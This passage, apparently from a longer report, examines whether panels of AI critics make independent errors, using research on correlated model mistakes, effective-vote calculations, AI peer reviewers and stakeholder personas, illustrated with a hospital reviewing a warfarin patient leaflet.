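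*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists ambiguous specifications among the causes of shared failures. Knight and Leveson didn't think ambiguity explained the shared failures they found, but Ron and colleagues traced some failures to a rule about angles that can be read two ways. AI critics also work from a specification, which is their prompt. If it asks whether a leaflet is "safe" without mentioning privacy, critics from several developers may all take "safe" to mean medically safe.

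### The effective number of votes

To see how much a panel loses through shared errors, give each critic a 1 for every leaflet it judges wrongly and a 0 for every other leaflet. The correlation between two critics' lists of ones and zeros, written φ, is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they err on exactly the same leaflets. For two critics with the same error rate p,

φ = (share of leaflets that both get wrong − p²) ÷ (p(1 − p)).

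Suppose two critics each misjudge 30% of the leaflets. If their errors were independent, they would both misjudge the same 9%. If they both misjudge the same 17.2%, then φ = (0.172 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21 = 0.39.

Now take k critics whose errors each have variance v, with an average correlation of φ between pairs. The variance of the share of critics who are wrong about a leaflet is

(1/k²) × [kv + k(k − 1)φv] = (v/k) × [1 + (k − 1)φ].

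In the square brackets, kv is the contribution of the critics taken one at a time, and k(k − 1)φv is the contribution of every critic's overlap with every other. For n independent critics the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ].

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula from survey sampling statistics to a panel of nine AI judges with an average φ of 0.391. The panel was worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. With a φ of 0.20, it would have been worth 9 ÷ 2.6, or about 3.5. As the number of judges k grows, the number of effective votes n approaches 1/φ without passing it, so at φ = 0.391 even a thousand judges would be worth less than 2.6 votes.

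| Number of critics | φ = 0 | φ = 0.10 | φ = 0.20 | φ = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Ceiling | none | 10 | 5 | 2.6 |

The formula measures how much less the panel's average varies as critics join, which differs somewhat from how often its majority is right. In the Condorcet example, nine judges all missed the same errors in a fifth of the leaflets. Their φ is 0.58, so the formula gives 1.6 votes, but their majority was as accurate as that of three to five independent judges. The formula is useful for comparing panels, but a hospital that wants to know how often its panel will be right has to measure that directly.

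### Shared errors across hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared errors on a much larger scale. It used the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on another, Helm. Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer.

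When two models both missed a question on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

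Sharing a developer raised models' agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture, which the researchers could check only on the first leaderboard, raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for these factors. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with an average model about 5.5 points more often, a larger effect than sharing a developer. A hospital that assembles a panel from the best model of each company is therefore likely to get critics that agree on errors more often than less accurate models would.

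The baseline of one third probably makes the overlap look a little worse than it is. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would pick the same wrong answer more often than random guessers. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the overlap, because accurate models that agree on the true answer would appear to share an error. Neither problem is likely to explain a pair of models that agrees almost every time.

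Kim and colleagues describe a related measure by Goel and colleagues (2025). It adjusts for accuracy, because accurate models would otherwise seem similar just for being right, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option. If two models both choose B, they count as less similar when one is almost certain and the other gives B and C nearly equal probabilities than when both are almost certain. With this measure, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

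Kim and colleagues show how errors shared by a judge and the model it grades can distort the grades. They had the most accurate model from each developer grade the others by comparing their answers with its own. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. The judges overrated weaker models, especially those from their own developer. They underrated stronger models because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had themselves answered incorrectly.

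### Nine judges, two votes

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout from Meta, and one model each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. They took four tests of 1,000 items each. In two of the tests, the judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For example, "The patient read the leaflet" neither follows from "The nurse gave the patient a leaflet" nor contradicts it. In the third test, they chose which of two explanations fitted a short story better. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three tests, and Kohli took the majority label as the right answer. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the judges picked the better of two chatbot responses.

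| Test | Average φ | Effective votes | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set (MNLI) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set (SNLI) | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Chatbot responses (RewardBench) | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

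The last column comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own error rates but voted independently. Condorcet's theorem predicts a large gain for such a panel, but the real panel scored 7 to 22 points lower than the simulated one. It beat its best member only on the first test, by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. On that test it also beat the average member, which was right 67.5% of the time. That comparison matters because nobody can identify the best judge without labelled cases.

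Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. On the first test, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli calculates that the rate would have been about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. A hospital that sent out every leaflet its panel passed unanimously might therefore get far more mistakes than it expected. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones. When the judges disagreed, the majority was wrong on 37% of items, so it would be sensible to send those cases to a pharmacist.

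The judges' errors might overlap because some items are hard for everybody. To test this, Kohli sorted the items by how much people had disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. If difficulty explained the overlap, φ would have stayed about the same, but it fell from 0.391 to an average of 0.060. This rules out difficulty for people as the main cause. Items that people find easy may still be hard for every language model, and the shuffle can't separate that from any other shared weakness.

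Using judges from different model families made little difference. The two OpenAI models had a φ of 0.437 and the two Meta models 0.435, while pairs from different families averaged 0.389. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different families, and the highest φ was 0.603, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, less than the original nine had been worth. That fits what Kim and colleagues found about accurate models. However, the panel had only two same-family pairs, and on RewardBench the gap between same-family and cross-family pairs was larger, at 0.109.

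Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made the problem slightly worse. On the first test, φ rose to 0.456, the effective number of votes fell to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy dropped from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that similar reasoning amplifies shared errors. Changing the wording, reordering the labels and making the answers more random barely changed φ. Weighting the judges by accuracy didn't help much either, since all the votes came from the same overlapping panel.

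### How far Kohli's result applies

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and even the newest of Kohli's judges are now well behind the best models, but evidence from autumn 2026 suggests that the overlap has not shrunk. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared recent fast models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with JEV, the service that returns probabilities and no text. On the errors that JEV made with most confidence, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, against 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For Perplexity's Decider, an open model of the same type as JEV, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the three developers also repeated the errors.

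These "errors" are disagreements with human labels, and some may reflect a difference in convention. On learners' essays, for example, the judges agreed with one another much more than with the human raters. They also tended to give lower marks on most of the rating tasks. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention. In Kohli's data, half of the mistakes on items that all nine judges got wrong came from choosing "contradiction" too readily, so the models may all apply a broader definition of contradiction than the public does. For a hospital, a shared convention has much the same effect as a shared error, because the panel will apply it to every leaflet and adding members won't correct it.

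Kohli's comparison with people is less secure. By the same formula, ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the nine models. But the calculation drew ten labels at random from the hundred for each item, so the ten "annotators" could be different people each time. The method therefore can't show how much the judgments of ten particular people, perhaps with the same training, would overlap. The human annotators also had an advantage because their own majority defined the right answer. Three pharmacists from one department might be worth fewer votes than these figures suggest.

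The remaining difficulty is the type of task. Kohli's judges chose among two or three labels, whereas a critic of a leaflet has to notice a fault that nobody has listed. Song's test of planted errors, in which one Claude review found 56 of 150, one GPT-5.4 review found 64, and both found 35 of the same ones, allows a rough comparison. The correlation between the two reviewers is

φ = (0.233 − 0.373 × 0.427) ÷ √(0.373 × 0.627 × 0.427 × 0.573) = 0.31.

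This is somewhat lower than Kohli's average, but it is one pair of reviews from one small experiment.

### Eight AI reviewers of research papers

Peer review of scientific papers offers far more data on finding faults. At a machine-learning conference, several reviewers separately read each submission, list its weaknesses and score it. The writers then reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and a senior researcher called the area chair recommends whether to accept it. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight AI reviewers go through these stages with 1,404 submissions. The submissions came from six conferences held between 2021 and 2025, and records of their human reviews exist. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), the models came from eight families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek.

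A single AI reviewer's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, and the model Kimi K3 came closest. But eight AI reviewers together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. This number isn't directly comparable with Kohli's 2.18 independent votes, because human reviewers' errors overlap too. The AI reviewers' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers'. Together, the eight AI reviewers still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised.

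The AI reviewers moved together through the later stages of reply, discussion and final decision, and their shared errors persisted. Newsroom America also describes a separate test in which nine AI systems decided whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human ones. Part of that difference is expected, because the conference had the same human reviews when it made its decision.

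Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out the weaknesses that the reviewers had missed, and discouraging conformity. None of them both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. A remedy needs to do both, because making critics worse can also lower the correlation between their errors. For example, a critic that tossed a coin over each leaflet would make errors that correlate with nobody else's, but its reviews would contain no information. Wei and colleagues conclude that AI reviews are useful for raising concerns, but they advise against relying on an AI panel to score papers without a person involved.

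Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI reviews and reached a similar view in their position paper, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. They describe a "hivemind effect", in which AI reviewers agree too much about each paper and also write similar things about different papers. The similarity across papers suggests that some of the agreement consists of stock complaints. If three critics each say that a leaflet "could be clearer", they haven't necessarily found a problem in it.

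All of this evidence treats human reviewers as the standard, and human reviewers can be wrong. If a person raised a mistaken objection, an AI panel that left it out did better than the figures imply. The main count of missed weaknesses also leaves out sound points that only the AI reviewers made. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals and found that the points only AI reviewers had raised were generally correct and well supported. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They found that the AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct.

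These results are consistent with the finding about correlation, because eight reviews can each be excellent even if the eighth adds little to the first seven. But the results do weaken the inference that an AI panel is worth less than three people in every respect. An experiment with planted faults avoids part of this problem, because the experimenter knows the fault is there. For the warfarin leaflet, the most important overlap is when critics miss the same known danger, such as the ibuprofen advice, whether or not a particular pharmacist would have noticed it.

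### Copies, different models and people

A model with no randomness in its answers will give nearly the same verdict each time it receives the same prompt. A panel of copies run this way has a φ close to 1 and is worth about one vote, whatever its size. Some randomness or a change of prompt will make copies differ, but in Song's test a second Claude review still found fewer new errors than a GPT-5.4 review did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that groups of different models reduced bias more than groups that used one model with several prompts.

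Using several model families instead of one seems to bring a small further benefit. Based on Kohli's averages on the first test, three judges from the same family would be worth 1.60 votes, and three from different families would be worth 1.69. The pattern is similar in Ron and colleagues' programs. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those by the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those by different agents.

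Pairs of judges varied widely around these averages. Kohli's lowest φ was 0.161 and the highest was 0.603, so the best pair was worth 1.72 votes and the worst 1.25. Knowing who developed the judges would not have been enough to tell which pair was which. A hospital would have to run candidate critics on labelled leaflets and calculate φ itself. Kohli's estimates stabilised after about 200 items. The hospital should also measure each critic's accuracy, as the example of the coin-tossing critic shows.

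Models can also differ a great deal without making independent mistakes. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles that leading journals had already published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. When Hamroun planted a flaw in each article, the models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. If the weakest and strongest of these models caught flaws independently, a panel of the two would find 67% (1 − 0.83 × 0.395). If the strongest caught everything that the weakest did, the panel would find only 60.5%. We can't determine from the individual rates alone which result a panel would get.

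A person may be a better partner for an AI critic than another AI. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that two AI reviewers of the same paper made the same criticism of the same thing about six times as often as two human reviewers did (20.9% against 3.4%). But on average, 27.1% of a human reviewer's points also appeared in an AI's review, hardly more than the 25.8% that appeared in another human's. Replacing one of several human reviewers with an AI therefore reduced the panel's variety only a little. Replacing a second would reduce it more, because the two AI reviewers would tend to repeat each other.

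### Human reviewers who use AI

This advantage depends on people forming their own views, but many reviewers now get help from AI. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) examined whether human panels are losing their variety as a result. The study used a language model to list the separate problems in each review and match those shared by two reviews of the same paper. Overlap is the number of shared problems divided by the number in whichever review raised fewer. If one review raises six problems and another raises eight, and they share two, the overlap is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%.

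At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 meeting to 21.3% for the 2027 meeting, whose reviews are already public. Reviewers raised about as many problems each as before, but three reviews of a paper together contained 19.0 distinct problems, down from 19.9, and the third review added 5.46 new ones instead of 6.12. Reviewers of the same paper still made mostly different criticisms.

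To see whether AI was involved, Gusev ran every review through a detector of AI-written text. Pairs of reviews flagged as AI-written overlapped more than pairs of unflagged reviews of the same paper, by 4.5 percentage points at the two latest ICLR meetings and 5.4 points across five groups of journals. Comparing reviews of the same paper matters because a glaring fault in a paper will attract the same criticism from everybody.

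The overlap doesn't seem to arise merely because AI-polished prose is easier to match. When Gusev had a model rewrite old human reviews while keeping their points, overlap rose by less than one percentage point. The detector also doesn't seem to be picking out reviewers who make common criticisms with or without AI. When Gusev applied it to reviews from before ChatGPT, the highest-scoring reviews overlapped no more than the others, or less.

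*AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that human reviewers find more of the faults they raise in the first five pages of a paper, whereas AI reviewers find many in the appendix, even beyond page 30, where people raise almost none. Gusev cites figures from the same research showing that the share of weaknesses in ICLR reviews that came from the appendix rose from 11.3% for the 2026 meeting to 27.6% for 2027. Reviewers could have suddenly started reading appendices themselves, but AI help seems the more likely cause.

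It is unclear how much of the lost variety is due to AI. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, and some of those reviews may contain AI-generated ideas that a person rewrote. The detector flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished, so it can't distinguish a reviewer who borrowed criticisms from one who only wanted help with English. Gusev also did not assign reviewers to use AI. Gusev cites a randomised trial at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning in which permission for limited AI use made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer and left scores and decisions almost unchanged. Reviewers could still have repeated each other's criticisms more often without changing the scores.

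The same thing could happen with the warfarin leaflet if the clinician and the privacy officer both pasted it into the same chatbot before writing their comments. Their reports might then consist mostly of one model's findings. The hospital could reduce this risk by having each person write down their own objections before consulting the chatbot.

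## Does assigning roles change what a model finds?

A hospital can't gather a clinician, a patient and a privacy officer to discuss every leaflet, but it could ask one model to play all three. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so this would help only if the roles changed what each copy noticed. A role might do that by directing the model's attention. A model may know that diagnoses are confidential and still overlook the reference to depression on the front page until its prompt mentions privacy. It is harder to see how a role could supply the patient's finding. The patient has trouble understanding the sentence about missed doses, but telling a model that it is a patient doesn't make the sentence difficult for the model.

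A role can also make a critic flag more leaflets without making it better at telling faulty ones from sound ones, and the two are easily confused. Suppose the hospital has 100 leaflets and has planted a confusing sentence in 50 of them. A neutral critic flags 30 of the faulty leaflets and 5 of the sound ones, so it is right about 75 of the 100 (30 + 45). The same critic, told to read as an anxious patient, flags 40 faulty leaflets and 15 sound ones. It catches ten more faults but raises ten more false alarms, so it is still right about 75 (40 + 35). The hospital might have got the same result by telling the neutral critic to flag anything doubtful.

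### ChatEval

The main early evidence in favour of personas comes from Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ChatEval*, which first appeared in 2023. They had AI referees decide which of two chatbots had better answered each of 80 open-ended questions, and treated the majority view of three human annotators as correct. In the main version, two referees with different roles, such as a member of the public and a critic, spoke in turn for two rounds. In a control version, both referees had the same role, "Annotator".

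| Set-up | Accuracy with GPT-3.5 | Accuracy with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One referee | 53.8% | 60.8% |
| Two referees with the same role, who discuss | 53.8% | not reported |
| Different roles, averaged without discussion | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Different roles, with discussion | 60.0% | 63.8% |

Chan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded. With GPT-3.5, neither roles nor discussion did much alone, but together they raised accuracy by about six percentage points, or five of the 80 questions. Even if the roles had corrected five verdicts and spoiled none, chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in sixteen. Accuracy varied by only about a point across five runs of the main comparison, but every run used the same 80 questions, so the runs can't show what would happen with different ones. With GPT-4, the gain over one referee was three points, or between two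 and three questions.

The same researchers also had referees rate 360 replies in chatbot conversations. The average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.544 to 0.552 with GPT-3.5 and from 0.658 to 0.684 with GPT-4. But for GPT-4's ratings of how well a reply was grounded in facts, the correlation fell from 0.774 to 0.722.

In another test, Chan and colleagues wrote roles for teams of specialist referees. One referee on the coding team was told "You are Guido van Rossum" (the creator of the Python programming language). The specialist teams matched or beat the other teams on questions in their own field. This fits the idea that a role directs attention, though each field had only a small share of the 80 questions.

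### MAJ-Eval

A member of the public and a critic are rather vague roles for reviewing a medical text. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent-as-Judge*, tried to base roles on what real stakeholders had told researchers. Their system, MAJ-Eval, works as follows:

1. The user selects research papers about the people concerned, preferably interview studies.
2. A model lists the groups that appear in each paper, along with their concerns and the supporting evidence. For example, clinicians want evidence that fits a patient's age and other illnesses. The model then merges similar groups and removes duplicate concerns.
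3. For each remaining concern, the model writes a persona with a job, a speciality, a temperament and social relationships. One is a 27-year-old teacher who prefers to ask children simple "what" questions.
4. The personas in each group score the output separately, then discuss it among themselves and may change their scores. A coordinating agent chooses who speaks next. The groups don't talk to one another.
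5. A final agent summarises the comments and averages the scores across the groups.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 70 question-and-answer pairs for parents reading stories to young children and 102 summaries of medical research. Experts had already rated both sets. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's scores for overall quality and the experts' ratings. It includes G-Eval, a single-judge method, for comparison.

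| Method | Stories, Claude 3.7 | Stories, Qwen3 | Medicine, Claude 3.7 | Medicine, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| ChatEval | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| MAJ-Eval with one-line roles | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| MAJ-Eval with full personas | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

MAJ-Eval with full personas did best in every column of the results Chen and colleagues published at a leading computational linguistics conference in July 2026. But the samples are small. With 70 items, a correlation of 0.47 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.63, so the differences of a few hundredths mean little.

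ChatEval did worse than a single judge in three of the four columns, so its earlier advantage did not carry over reliably. The comparison may be unfair to ChatEval because its prompt was designed for comparing two answers. In the examples that Chen and colleagues print, the referees' responses include complaints that the second assistant supplied nothing.

The roles seem to have shifted the model's focus. With Claude, MAJ-Eval's ratings of whether a question suited young children had a correlation of 0.40 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.20 for G-Eval. On grammar, MAJ-Eval's correlation was 0.14, below G-Eval's 0.20. Chen and colleagues suggest that their simulated teachers and parents gave more weight to education than to grammar, as real ones might.

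It is less clear that the personas themselves caused the improvement, because MAJ-Eval also differs from a single judge in reading each output many times, including discussion, and using prompts that contain concerns taken from research papers. Replacing the full personas with one-line roles such as "You are a preschool teacher" tests only the value of the detail. The detail made little difference for the stories and more for the medical summaries, where it raised the correlation by 0.09 and 0.15. But it includes the stakeholders' concerns, which a designer could give to a critic with no name, age or temperament.

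The study also didn't include a comparison with an equal number of neutral critics. Chen and colleagues estimate that discussion in four groups uses about 73,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per output, while the G-Eval judge returns only scores. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra computation.

The results for separate groups also cast doubt on whether roles change what a model finds, because the model seems to have used much the same ability under each name. When Claude scored whether answers addressed their questions, its scores as simulated children, one of them four years old, correlated at 0.43 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.40 for its scores as simulated teachers. In the medical test, simulated members of the public judged the strength of evidence about as well as simulated experts in systematic reviews (0.25 against 0.26). Since all the human ratings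 came from experts, the test can't show whether the simulated children or patients judged as real ones would.

### Seven stakeholders in American rulemaking

Comments on proposed government rules allow a more direct comparison with stakeholders. American federal agencies normally publish a draft of a new rule, invite comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments in *DOCKET*. Different groups raised different concerns, as the argument for stakeholder roles would predict. Economic concerns made up 63% of industry's claims, and legal concerns 67% of law firms'. Labour unions wrote most often about safety (39%).

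Spangher and colleagues gave language models the draft rules from 558 proceedings and asked how the rules should change. Another model compared the answers with 43,371 claims by real commenters. In the persona version, each model answered once as each of seven kinds of stakeholder, and the researchers pooled the seven answers.

| Model | Its claims that people also made, without personas | With personas | People's claims that it also made, without personas | With personas |
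|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.5% | 21.0% | 27.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.6% | 19.8% | 40.4% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 20.3% | 37.8% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 45.6% |

Spangher and colleagues attribute most of the rise in the last two columns to volume, because the persona versions typically made three to six times as many claims and so raised more of the issues that matter. Seven neutral answers, pooled in the same way, might have raised many of the same issues. Llama was an exception, gaining 12 points without such an increase in volume, so its personas may have helped it to cover more.

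About four fifths of the GPT models' claims still matched nothing a commenter had said. Some of these may have been good points that the commenters had missed, but someone would have to read them all to find out.

When a model wrote as a labour union, it took a different stance on the rule but still argued mainly about procedure and economics. Agreement with what unions had actually said changed by a few points for the GPT models and by 10 to 18 points for the two Llama models. About 60% of GPT-5-mini's claims were procedural, compared with 16% of people's, and only 0.8% drew on experience, compared with 5.8% of people's. The patient's complaint about the missed-dose sentence would be an argument from experience.

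Spangher and colleagues conclude that personas change a model's stance and style more than its material. Even the effect on style was modest. Personas moved the measures of style and framing by less than eight points, and hardly changed one measure of GPT-5-mini's style. Earlier studies had found that personas could bring a model's survey answers closer to those of the group it was imitating. Spangher and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the formal language of a draft rule makes the model write more like lawyers and officials, whatever its persona. A patient leaflet uses plainer language, so a persona might have more effect there.

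### Strict and lenient reviewers

Some personas describe a reviewer's standards rather than the group the reviewer represents. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) had one model review 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, under a range of personas. They compared its recommendations with the conference's accept or reject decisions.

| Reviewer | Decisions that matched the conference's |
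|---|---|
| Critical | 53.6% |
| Permissive | 46.8% |
| Neutral | 70.6% |
| Empiricist, concerned with experiments | 67.6% |
| Pedagogical, concerned with clear explanation | 70.3% |
| Theorist, concerned with formal arguments | 71.9% |
| Majority of all personas | 75.1% |
| Metareviewer that read all the reviews | 81.8% |
| Average human reviewer | 83.9% |

Of the 1,963 papers, 1,070 (54.5%) counted as rejected. A reviewer that rejected every paper would have done slightly better than the critical persona, and one that accepted every paper would have come within two points of the permissive persona. The critical and permissive instructions largely determined the verdict in advance. The personas assigned a particular subject did about as well as the neutral reviewer.

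A majority vote of all the personas did better than any single persona, so they can't all have been wrong about the same papers. But repeated neutral reviews would also vary somewhat, and Sahu and colleagues don't compare the mixed panel with a panel of neutral reviewers, so the improvement is hard to credit to the roles. The metareviewer's higher score is even harder to credit to them, because the metareviewer also checked the reviewers' claims against the paper and a summary of related research. Its results were also erratic, with accuracy falling from 74.8% to 61.2% when a base reviewer was added to the three best personas.

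The personas had a much larger effect on the text of the reviews. Sahu and colleagues had another model compare pairs of reviews on qualities such as depth, clarity and helpfulness, then converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. The empiricist was rated 1558 and the neutral reviewer 1136. That gap implies the judging model would pick the empiricist's review about 92% of the time, yet the empiricist's decisions were three points less accurate. A hospital could be misled if it chose its critics by how thorough their reports sounded.

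In a smaller but more detailed example, *The Patent Lottery*, Jang, Zidny and colleagues (2026) simulated patent examiners reviewing ten applications that real examiners had rejected. An appeal board had upheld five of the rejections and overturned the other five. Seven simulated examiners had a prompt that called them very strict and said they tended to reject applications, and seven had the opposite prompt.

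The strict examiners never granted a patent. They rejected the application in 31 of 35 decisions where the board had upheld the rejection, and in 29 of 35 where the board had overturned it. The lenient examiners granted a patent in 15 of 35 decisions in both groups. By the board's standard, the labels therefore affected the verdicts far more than the merits of the applications did. Neutral examiners rejected 53 of 70 in the first group and 58 of 70 in the second, so the model failed to distinguish the two groups even without a persona.

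The meaning of a label can also depend on the model. Jang and colleagues ran the strict prompt on a second model for one of the applications. The first model's strict examiners split between rejecting the application and asking for amendments. Six of the second model's seven asked for amendments, apparently because the second model interpreted "strict" as "careful".

### Convergence and caricature

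Personas from one model can also sound alike. Chen and colleagues print ChatEval's review of a question for children, "what do you use to cut hay?", with the answer "a mower". The member of the public and the critic gave the same score and, word for word, the same assessment. The second persona could see the first's assessment, so it may have copied it. Jang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hu and Collier, in which personas explained only a small part of the variation in how models labelled texts. They also cite more recent work on "diversity collapse", in which agents with different descriptions drift towards similar outputs.

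When a persona does change the output, it may produce an outsider's idea of the group. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. A model speaking as a member of a group often sounded more like outsiders imitating that group than like its members, and its answers varied less than real people's. They trace these results to how models learn. Online text seldom identifies its writer's background, so a model can't easily separate what a group says about itself from what others say about it. Training also favours likely answers over unusual ones.

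A model playing a 78-year-old on warfarin might ask for larger print, because people often write that older patients need it. A real patient of that age might read the print easily but sort her tablets into a weekly box, so an instruction to take a missed dose when she remembers would leave her unsure which compartment to open. A hospital that relied on the simulated patient would enlarge the print and might believe it had met older patients' needs.

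The case for personas is stronger when the critic can talk to the system under review. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026) describes a panel of 32 AI judges with different personalities and expertise, who talk to an AI system before rating it. In this setup, a persona can change what the system says as well as how the judge rates it. An impatient user who asks a chatbot about warfarin in five words may get a dangerous answer that a careful user would never see. A printed leaflet is the same for every reader, so a persona can't change its content.

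### Assigned and sincere dissent

For critics who argue a side, it also matters whether they believe it. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared groups in which one member really disagreed with groups in which one member was assigned to argue against the majority as devil's advocate. None of the three versions of the role they tried did as well as sincere dissent at getting the rest of the group to come up with more and better solutions.

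This result doesn't transfer directly to AI critics, because people may discount an objection when they know the speaker was assigned to make it, and a judge model needn't be told. In Kim and colleagues' scoring system, a critic told to attack did better than one given neutral instructions. But the judge still learns little from an assigned objection in itself, as with the strict patent examiners.

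An AI critic comes closer to sincere dissent if it is free to approve the leaflet but objects anyway. To object when the other critics approve, it needs something that leads it to a different conclusion, such as different training or a document they haven't seen, and an instruction to disagree provides neither.

### Giving critics different work

A designer who wants critics to find different things can give them different tasks instead of different personas, most simply by giving each one a separate checklist. The privacy critic might check whether a visitor could infer a diagnosis from the front page, and the readability critic might check whether any sentence contains more than one instruction. MAJ-Eval's method of extracting concerns from interviews would work well for drafting these lists, and patients could correct a list much more easily than a description of a fictional person. A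 checklist covers only faults that somebody has thought of, so the hospital could keep one critic with an open-ended prompt to look for others.

Jang and colleagues used numbers instead of labels to set how strict each critic should be, and linked some of the numbers to written rules. For example, an examiner with a threshold above 0.6 must find an explicit suggestion in earlier patents before treating a combination of known ideas as obvious, while one with a threshold below 0.4 may rely on common sense. This makes the standard visible and easier to adjust, but it doesn't guarantee better judgment. Across 100 applications, the most lenient profile rejected only 0.5% of the time, although the appeal board had upheld the original rejection in nearly half of the cases.

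Separate documents can change what information a critic has. Spangher and colleagues gave models a few facts taken from people's comments on other rules. The share of GPT-5's claims that people had also made rose from 18.1% to 24.7%, compared with 20.3% for the personas. They conclude that the models lacked information more than instructions. However, GPT-5 covered only 28.6% of people's claims when given the facts, down from 37.8%, and the share of matching claims rose much less for GPT-5-mini (19.6% to 21.2%).

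Giving reviewers summaries of related research also had mixed effects in Sahu and colleagues' experiment. The empiricist's F1, the combined score that Song also used, rose from 64.8 to 70.7 and the theorist's from 69.9 to 71.9, but the pedagogical reviewer's fell from 70.5 to 68.2. It seems sensible to give each critic a document that suits its task. The privacy critic, for example, needs to know who is likely to see the leaflet.

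Withholding documents from a critic can also help. The hospital can give a critic only the leaflet and ask what a patient should do on Tuesday morning after forgetting Monday's tablet. A wrong answer may reveal that the leaflet omits a step the writer took for granted. This test wouldn't reliably catch the missed-dose sentence in the draft, which is complete but hard to read, and a model may also fill a gap in the leaflet from its own knowledge of warfarin.

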